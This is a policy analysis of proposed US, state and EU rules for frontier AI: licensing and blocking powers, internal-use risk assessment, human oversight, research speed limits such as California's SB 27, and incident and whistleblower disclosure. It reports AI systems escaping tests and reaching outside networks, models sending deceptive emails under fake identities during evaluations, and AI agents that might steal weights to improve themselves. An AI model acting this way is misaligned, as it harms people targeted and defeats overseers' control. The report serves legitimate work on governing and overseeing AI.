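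The effect of a blocking power depends heavily on its details, as Anthropic's two proposals show. Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests a firm check before release, but his company's June framework is less definite. It lists options for a power to "block or deter" dangerous releases and leaves room for lawmakers to begin with a lighter version. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if an assessment found a significant catastrophic risk. It could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until the developer corrected the problem.

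Under the framework, lawmakers could also limit the agency's power. They could require it to go to court for every remedy, and could forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. In an emergency, a block could take effect at once but lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October, contained a much weaker combination. The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, but it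 would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

The change matters most when an evaluator has already found a serious danger. Under one of the June options, the agency could act on that finding without proving the danger again. Under the October draft, the department would have to prove it from the beginning, perhaps while the model was already in use. Judges would see evidence from both parties, but a model can spread through thousands of businesses before a technical trial ends. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on state law and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

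| Design | Before release | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | Private verifiers assess the model and the developer needs approval | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | Government evaluators test the model against federal standards | The Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act (revised House bill) | Private verifiers assess the model, with no binding federal safety standards | The government, through a power to block |
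| Anthropic's framework, June | The developer publishes reports and an outside evaluator reviews them | An agency, directly or through a court |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators who may certify themselves assess the model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

The best compromise among these designs is probably a law that bars the release of any covered model until a qualified evaluator has finished testing it, and that allows a model to be blocked based on the results. The developer could not benefit from a delay in testing, and it would not have to prove that its model could never cause a disaster.

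### The unpublished federal review

The June executive order ruled out a mandatory licence, but the review it led to has some features of one. Officials presented the framework to leading AI companies at the White House in early August and did not plan to publish it. Much of what the public knows about it comes from *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

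The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, and the tests used to decide may be classified. A developer can submit a model, ideally one that is nearly ready to launch, for up to 30 days of review by officials from several parts of the administration.

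During the review, the model would have to stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited access for the developer's own employees. This would partly cover the period before release, which rules that begin at release miss. It would also make the review more expensive for the developer, because engineers who use the model for their own work would have to stop.

Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, said the administration was devising a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Given the June export controls, the comparison with a licence reasonably describes the pressure on a company. Under a real licensing regime, however, the company would have a published standard to meet and could usually challenge the decision in court.

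Trahan argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". There is a case for keeping some tests secret, since a developer could train its model to pass known questions and a criminal could learn which attacks worry the government. These risks do not justify hiding who must apply, how long a review takes or what a developer can do about an unfavourable result.

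### Why aircraft are easier to certify

Aviation authorities license nearly everything involved in a flight. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of a new airliner, the factory's production system and each finished aircraft. Pilots and airlines also need certificates. An aircraft of a new design can make test flights under an experimental certificate, which restricts where it flies and whom it carries.

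Legislators could copy that layered approach for AI. An experimental permit for a frontier model could allow tests only in a sealed network, while a person watches and can stop the agents. Such a permit would have been more useful than a release licence in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

The comparison is weaker on evidence. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, and they understand the physics well enough to predict how a wing will behave in untested conditions. FAA guidance treats a failure that would destroy an airliner as acceptable only if its probability is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a model whose users make unpredictable requests and sometimes try to defeat its safeguards.

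Simple statistics show how far away such certainty is. If testers make n independent attempts to get weapons instructions out of a model and all of them fail, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about:

> 3 ÷ n

After 200 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be 1.5%. At that rate, if criminals made 10,000 similar attempts, about 150 might succeed. The actual number could be higher, because criminals share methods that work and do not choose their attempts at random.

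An airliner also stays much the same after certification, and its owner cannot copy it. Its maker must apply again before making a major design change. AI models change so often that reviewing every update would soon leave an authority with a backlog. The authority could require a new application only when a model gained a dangerous ability, a new set of tools or weaker safeguards. Anthropic's framework uses a similar trigger for new public reports.

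Even in aviation, regulators can certify a design that has a serious defect. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after letting Boeing's employees do much of the checking. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. It could find every airliner and keep it on the ground, but no authority could find every copy of an open-weight model and stop people from using it.

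### What a delay has to achieve

A licence costs something every time a safe model waits for approval. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a 45-day review delays a model that would have brought society $10 million in benefits a day. The delay costs $450 million. If the catastrophe that the review is meant to prevent would cost $100 billion, the review has to reduce its probability by at least:

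> $450 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points

Even a perfect review would cost more than it saved for a model with a 0.3% chance of causing the catastrophe. If the chance were 1%, the review would be worthwhile if it removed at least 45% of the risk. A 30-day review would cost $300 million, so it would need to reduce the probability by only 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

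The authority also has to account for the safe models it wrongly holds back. Suppose developers plan 100 releases, one of which would cause the $100 billion catastrophe, and the review has a 50% chance of catching it. The review also delays 5% of safe models by another 180 days, at a cost of $1.8 billion each. The table compares reviewing every model with reviewing only the 20 that look most dangerous, assuming the harmful one is among them.

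| Illustrative cost or benefit | All 100 models | The riskiest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 45-day reviews | $45 billion | $9 billion |
| Safe models wrongly held back | $9 billion (five models) | $1.8 billion (one model) |
| Total cost | $54 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Expected loss avoided | $50 billion | $50 billion |

The broad licence costs slightly more than it saves, while the narrow one saves more than four times its cost. This result depends on choosing the right 20 models. If a cheap screening test had only a 20% chance of including the harmful model, the expected saving would fall to $10 billion and the narrow licence would not be worthwhile either.

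The size of the possible loss matters even more. If the catastrophe were a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, a 45-day delay would need to reduce its probability by only 0.0045 percentage points to justify the cost of the delay. People who disagree about licensing often disagree about this figure, and testing a single model can't settle the disagreement.

How much a delay would harm society is also uncertain. A developer may lose $10 million a day in sales while its customers use an older model or a competitor's, in which case society loses much less than the company does. But if the new model can find flaws in hospital software, a delay leaves those flaws open to attackers for longer. The authority could reduce that risk by letting vetted defenders use the model during the review.

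### Small companies and open weights

The cost of applying for a license can protect established companies from competition. If testing and legal work cost $20 million, a developer with billions in revenue can easily afford them, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank may have to give up. Smaller laboratories already worry about the voluntary review. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and some companies fear that customers will prefer models they regard as government-approved.

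Requiring a licence only from large developers answers most of the objection about cost. Anthropic's framework applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. An authority could also require a small company with a dangerous biology model to apply, but test the model at public expense. It could let any developer volunteer for the same tests, so that an approved label doesn't become a privilege of large companies.

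Open-weight models are harder to license. Nolan reports that the federal review appears to leave them out, although Washington worries most about those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These Chinese companies are close behind the leading American developers. The United States could bar American cloud companies from hosting such a model without a licence, but anyone with enough hardware could still download it and run it privately.

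American licensing can more easily delay the spread of a dangerous capability than prevent it. If a foreign company will publish an equally capable model in six months, refusing a licence today prevents at most about six months of misuse. That delay is much more valuable if people use it to repair software or prepare medical countermeasures.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better protected against any AI model, including those no American authority has approved.

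Resilience is a strong argument for supplementing licences but a weaker one for doing without them, because no recovery measure can bring back people killed by an engineered disease. Anthropic's framework recommends both kinds of protection, and notes that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. Governments would therefore have to start on them well before a licensing authority first refused a model.

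### Weak tests and political abuse

Licensing also assumes that someone can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. The Washington Examiner article argues that testers can learn a lot about a model but "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". If so, a law that required proof of safety would prevent every release if applied literally. Officials would probably approve models anyway, and the public might mistake approval for a guarantee.

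Tests can still justify refusing a licence. If a model repeatedly helps novices design a pathogen, the authority can keep it off the market without a complete science of AI safety. A licence could also expire after a year, so that officials have to reassess the model using better tests. A developer could begin with a few thousand users before applying to serve millions.

A licensing authority that tests models for dangerous abilities should have to meet the same containment rules as a developer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. According to Nolan, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them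 internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring.

Control over releases also gives a government power over companies it dislikes. An official could approve a supporter's application while leaving a critic's unanswered, and blame the delay on a need for further tests. Secret criteria would make this favoritism hard to prove. Hashim attributes the weakness of Anthropic's October draft partly to the company's experience of a "capricious executive branch". Mowshowitz, whom he quotes, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears that the government will be unable to enforce rules against everyone.

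Legislators can make licensing power harder to abuse. Anthropic's June framework would require an agency to treat equally capable models alike and ignore matters unrelated to their risk, and its decisions would be subject to fast appeal in court. A president would find it harder to direct an independent authority whose leaders have fixed terms than a group of White House officials. The authority should also have to publish its reasons, with dangerous technical details removed.

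If these protections are too strong, the authority may be unable to stop a model that is about to cause harm. A short emergency block avoids much of this conflict. The authority could block a release for 14 days based on a written finding, and the developer could then resume the release unless a judge extended the block. The judge should weigh what would be lost by keeping a safe model off the market against the harm a dangerous one could do.

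## Legal duties for keeping AI under human control

If a judge blocks a model's release, the developer can still use it internally, where it may already be writing code and planning experiments. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the companies can release their strongest models safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

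A law that applied only at release would not cover a model that a company never released. It could even encourage developers to keep their best models internal to avoid the cost of testing and approval. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A thief can copy an unreleased model's weights, and the model can escape from a test, as one of OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over how it secured and monitored its tests. According to Focal News, OpenAI has acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks.

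An unreleased model can also do AI research. If it helps its developer train a better model, and that model helps train the next, the developer could soon be running a system several generations ahead of anything an outside authority has tested.

### Assessing risk before internal use

California's SB 53 already makes large developers describe, in their published safety frameworks, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains similar duties, as Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A developer would have to describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model internally, and periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, though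 the developer still judges its own risks under these provisions.

Two proposals from late 2026 go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for federal legislation, the first of which is a duty to assess risk. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a company would have to assess the model's alignment (whether it does what its developer intends) and the company's monitoring and security each time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. The government could block internal training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The SAFE AI Act, still a House discussion draft, would add government tests before internal use.

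An assessment at the start of training can cover only the company's precautions, as with a licence for a training run. The second assessment can include test results, but its value depends on how the company plans to use the model. A model that summarizes documents for the legal department poses less risk than the same model with permission to change its successor's training code. A law should therefore require a new assessment when a company gives a model much wider permissions, even if the model has not changed.

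### Securing weights and stopping models

SB 53 also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Each company chooses its own protections and must then follow its plan. Fist and colleagues expect weights and research results to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services and rival companies as AI takes over more research. Their list of possible thieves also includes AI agents trying to improve their own capabilities. They propose that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the CIA help companies with counterintelligence, which is sensible because few private companies can keep out a determined foreign government on their own.

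A published plan is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Anthropic had already published a good deal about its security when it moved staff to security work in the autumn of 2026. It then found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though many may have been minor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A legal standard could require companies to have outsiders attack their defences as a test, and could become stricter as models became more capable. FedScoop reports that the June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, evaluate the security protocols that protect weights.

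California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they could, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law does not require them to have this ability either. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would let the government stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger", in the words of the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

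Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026) points out that a legal power to shut down an AI system is of little use unless people know what evidence triggers it, who can give the order and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Suppose a developer has thousands of copies of a model running experiments in three data centres, two of which belong to a cloud company. To stop the model, the developer's staff would have to find every copy and get the cloud company to cooperate. A law could require a shutdown drill twice a year and make the developer record how long each one took.

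Officials can stop an internal model with less hesitation than a public one, because no outside users, such as hospitals, depend on it. The developer loses research time but can recover most of it if the alarm proves false.

### Requiring human oversight

The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI, the federal testing body, to require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

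CAISI would have to specify which decisions need human approval. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) proposes letting routine work proceed at full speed but requiring people to approve a written case for steps that are harder to reverse, such as changing the training process or the tests for the next model. Creating or deploying a successor would always need human approval. A rule like this is easier to enforce than a general duty of oversight, because an inspector can check whether a named employee approved a training run before it began.

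The employee also needs enough time and understanding to refuse. Ginns and colleagues note that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and finance assume that people can understand the work, keep up with it and hold someone responsible for it. If AI systems propose 500 changes to a training method overnight and a manager approves them all the same morning, the company has met the approval requirement without a proper review. Several proposals therefore limit the speed of the research as well as requiring people to approve it.

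### Bans, bounds and speed limits

The simplest limit on self-improving AI is a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill that would prohibit it until federal safeguards existed and would add criminal penalties, according to a CNBC report that Stan (2026) covers in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. California's December package includes a temporary moratorium. A ban must define self-improvement, though, and Amodei argues that people wrongly treat it as all or nothing. AI companies have used models for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor could do the same. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and says that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon.

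The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI regulate the pace of AI development. CAISI could require a developer to specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which would include computing power and perhaps research staff or data.

A bound on capabilities is closer to what people fear, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. Scores on a fixed set of tests also level off once models get nearly every question right, even if the models keep improving. A developer can plan for a bound on inputs in advance, but better methods weaken it. If CAISI let the computing power used for each new model double every year, and researchers also tripled what they could achieve with a given amount, models would improve each year as if computing power had grown sixfold.

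The developer would specify the bounds, so CAISI would need the power to reject any that were too loose. The delay before the bounds apply is a bigger problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power to halt models would apply almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to take effect. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, a bound on research might not apply until September 2028.

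Amodei's speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. To pace progress more broadly, he would bar companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power companies use for research.

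Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version of the waiting period. It promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how inadequate he found the 14 days. Lifland is more positive. In his model, a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if companies kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation by about two months. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain.

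"Significantly greater" is the weakest part of Amodei's definition. A company could make ten small improvements to a model instead of one large one and argue that none of them started the waiting period. Lifland's two-month estimate assumes that the wait applies to every improvement.

### SB 27 and one developer

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a waiting period with a cap on research computing. The bill dates from 7 December 2026, and the legislature has not yet considered it. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

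Lifland and colleagues set out the bill's figures, but the two most important, the size of the cap and the length of the delay, are still blank. The example below assumes a cap of 40% and a delay of 60 days, the lower end of Amodei's range.

| Provision | Figure in SB 27 | Hypothetical developer |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on frontier AI research | More than $1 billion in 12 months | $4 billion, so it passes the test |
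| Largest model | More than 10²⁵ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so it passes the test |
| Start of both limits | 1 April 2027 | Covered from the first day |
| Maximum research share of computing | Blank | 60% at the start, 40% allowed |
| Delay before research use | Blank | 60 days |
| Maximum fine per violation per day | $1 million or a blank share of global revenue, whichever is greater | At least $1 million |

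Research computing includes training, experiments and running AI agents. Suppose the developer's chips perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations a month: 3 × 10²⁶ for research, 1.5 × 10²⁶ for customers and 0.5 × 10²⁶ for safety work. Its research share is:

> 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

To reach 40%, it could move 1 × 10²⁶ operations a month from research to customers or safety, which would cut research computing by a third. Or it could keep all its research and rent more chips for customers until the monthly total reached 7.5 × 10²⁶, because 3 ÷ 7.5 is also 40%. That would be expensive but would not slow the research. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon has mixed feelings about it because it uses fractional caps.

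Under the delay, a developer that finishes a new model on 10 May 2027, for example, can sell it, test it, train it further and use it for safety and security work from the first day. But until 9 July, it cannot use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. Its researchers can keep using older models in the meantime.

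The delay runs from the last change to the model's weights. If engineers fine-tune the model on 1 June, the 60 days start again and end on 31 July. A developer that updated its only version every month could never use it for research. The developer would probably leave one copy unchanged for its researchers and keep updating another for customers, so the bill should make clear that each copy has its own waiting period.

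From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the rate of progress or require that a minimum share of computing go to safety. Before doing so, it would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* (2026). Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the delay every quarter.

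If the developer ignored the cap for 30 days and the courts counted one violation a day, the $1 million figure would allow fines of up to $30 million, or 0.75% of the developer's annual research budget. A company in a close race might pay that willingly. The fine's effect therefore depends mainly on the share of revenue, which is still blank.

The April 2027 start date is ambitious because a California law normally takes effect in the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of each house vote for it as an urgent measure. Lifland and colleagues still worry that April 2027 could be too late. One of them puts the median date for an AI system that matches the best human AI researchers at May 2027, and the others put it later that year.

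### Measuring automated research

Lawmakers who want to limit automated research need to know how much of it there is, but AI companies' figures measure different things. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. OpenAI has reported an elevenfold rise in agent workdays per researcher over five months, according to Ginns and colleagues. That figure measures how much researchers use agents, but it doesn't distinguish valuable experiments from repeats of failed ones.

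A share of work cannot easily be turned into a speed-up. Suppose Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly but did not help with the rest. The work would then take 74% as long as before, so the greatest possible speed-up would be:

> 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help with research, which suggests a larger effect. Both results can be right, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and because benchmark scores don't rise in proportion to hours of research. METR's assessment deserves more weight because it comes from outside the company and measures the result that matters more to the public. But it covers past progress at only one developer, so a regulator cannot use it to determine how fast the next model will improve.

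Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He meant AI that helps to build its successors, which is much broader than Amodei's "full RSI", and the situation may have changed between the two statements. Even so, a law that applied once a company admitted to a speed-up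 would give the company a reason to report none.

SB 27 avoids this problem by limiting computing power and setting a date, neither of which requires estimating the speed-up. Its monthly reports would still provide evidence about the speed-up, including surveys of employees about how much AI helps them.

### Relabelling research to comply

A company can count its chips accurately and still mislead a regulator about what they are used for. The hypothetical developer above has to reduce its research share from 60% to 40%. Suppose it spends a third of its research computing, or 1 × 10²⁶ operations a month, on teaching models to follow instructions more reliably. This work makes the models safer, but it also makes them better research assistants. If the developer moves it from "research" to "safety" in the monthly report, its reported research share falls to 40% even though it uses its chips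 exactly as before.

The developer could also get around the bill by creating a separate product team, treating it as a customer and letting it run experiments that help the researchers. Because the bill allows evaluation during the delay, the developer could also ask a new model to design a better training method as part of an evaluation. Using that method for the next model would break the rule on output, but an outsider could detect the breach only by discovering where the method came from.

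Developers could also manipulate the count. Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. A company with several kinds of chips could assign research to whichever chips made its reported share look smallest, while a company with only one kind would have less opportunity to do this.

The bill does not require independent verification of the reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator has no power to audit them before then. That is too late for a rule that depends so heavily on how a company classifies its own work. If outside assessors are not ready by April 2027, the state could at least require companies to keep the underlying records so assessors could check the early reports later.

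Legislators could also make relabelling harder by prescribing one counting method and counting work with both safety and capability benefits towards the research cap unless the developer shows that it shouldn't count. The cap would then have to be a little higher, because it would include some real safety research. The delay requires fewer judgments, because it applies to one model for a fixed time. An assessor could look for the new model's name in the records of research projects, and an employee would know whether colleagues were using it.

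### The case for and against slowing research

Supporters mainly want time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 could gain about a year, though they call that estimate quite optimistic. Safety researchers could use the time, and governments could negotiate stronger limits. The benefit depends on how people use the time. Anthropic used part of its six-week delay to fix security issues, but a company that spent six weeks preparing a larger training run would do little to improve safety.

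Critics doubt that the speed-up is large enough to justify slowing down. Before publishing their recommendations with colleagues, Fist and Khan found evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but thought it less clear how much this would accelerate AI's capabilities or create severe risks. They are not sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, and they worry that governments might regulate badly.

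Slowing AI development would mean losing some of its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so even he has reason to regret a delay. SB 27 reduces this loss by letting customers use a new model at once, though later models would arrive more slowly. The cap also encourages companies to give customers some of the computing power they now use for research. Fist and colleagues would want something similar if slowing down became necessary, with resources moved from the riskiest research into safety and wider use of existing AI.

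Foreign competition is a harder objection to answer. California cannot limit research in China, and Fist and colleagues warn that American rules without an international agreement could put American companies at a disadvantage. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland, by contrast, thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so the United States should pause research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

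An agreement would require each country to check what the other's chips were doing. Fist and colleagues say that no technology for doing this is mature and that, by some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world are working on it. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests an exception to company speed limits that would let a developer go faster if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a statute, this exception could defeat the rule, since most developers can name a rival they consider reckless, so a public authority should decide whether it applies.

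Uncertainty about how much AI speeds up research favours a delay over a cap. If new models contribute little to research, keeping researchers away from them for 60 days does a company little harm. If the models contribute a great deal, the delay slows progress when people most need time. A cap takes computing power away from research in either case. Lifland and colleagues want both, because they expect the cap to slow progress immediately and the delay to matter more once AI does most of the research. Legislators who doubt that this will happen soon could enact the delay first and add the cap if an outside assessment, like METR's, found that progress had accelerated sharply.

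## Requiring disclosure of safety plans, tests and incidents

Outsiders can judge whether a company is moving too fast only if they know what it has built and what has gone wrong. Disclosure laws provide some of that information by requiring developers to publish a safety framework, write a report on each model, and report incidents to the authorities, and by protecting employees who reveal what the company left out.

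### A plan the company writes for itself

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

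The statute sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that developers need only describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with weak security could probably comply by describing that security accurately and keeping to its plan.

The words "comply with" give the plan legal force. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking a commitment in its plan, even if the breach hurt nobody. Legislators left the choice of tests and safeguards to the companies, which know their models better. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the plan.

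New York and Illinois take the same approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail", which California's law does not. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, copies California's list but does not require a plan until 1 January 2028.

### Model reports

A developer must publish a model report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document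 that many companies already publish with a model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, to make developers' claims about their models easier to verify.

Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish anything about risk. If a company with $400 million in revenue released a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to list the languages the model supports in its report, but it wouldn't have to disclose whether anyone had tested the model for weapons knowledge.

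Developers do not have to publish a report on a model they use only internally. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months by default, but California lets the developer specify another "reasonable schedule". New York and Illinois require the state to agree to any alternative schedule.

EU officials get an earlier look. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers that sign the voluntary code send a Safety and Security Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, before putting a model on the market. The report covers the model's behaviour, the developer's risk analysis and safeguards, and any outside evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The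 developer must update the report as the risks change.

### Incident reports

The three state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly, so they don't cover most escapes that hurt nobody. When an event qualifies, the report can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use. None of the laws requires the developer to explain the cause or attach logs. The RAISE Act lets New York's new AI office consider further reporting rules, including rules on what companies learn after an incident.

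California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The law does not define discovery, so a company might argue that it discovers an incident only when its lawyers confirm it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. That could be the police, so the office that collects incident reports may hear about the most urgent cases later.

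The EU Act requires reports to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The code of practice adds deadlines, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The two-day limit applies even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the duties cover a model's whole life, so an accident during training could be reportable.

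If a developer's model harms an organization, none of the state laws requires the developer to tell that organization. Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a rule that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A duty to notify victims would help most when the victim, unlike Hugging Face, has not noticed the hack.

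### Protected whistleblowing

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection does not cover leaks to journalists.

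An engineer on the advertising team who comes across the same danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and so may not help if the danger violates no law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill before passing it, although contractors often test models.

Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter, except any director the employee accuses. If the company fires the employee, the employee can sue and must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the employee anyway. This high standard helps employees because the company holds most of the records.

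SB 315 copies much of this but creates no private right to sue, so an employee in Illinois would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, which CSIS found unusual among the frameworks it compared. Signatories to the EU's code are asked to protect whistleblowers.

The table compares the four laws. The EU's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Hill (2025) explained in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

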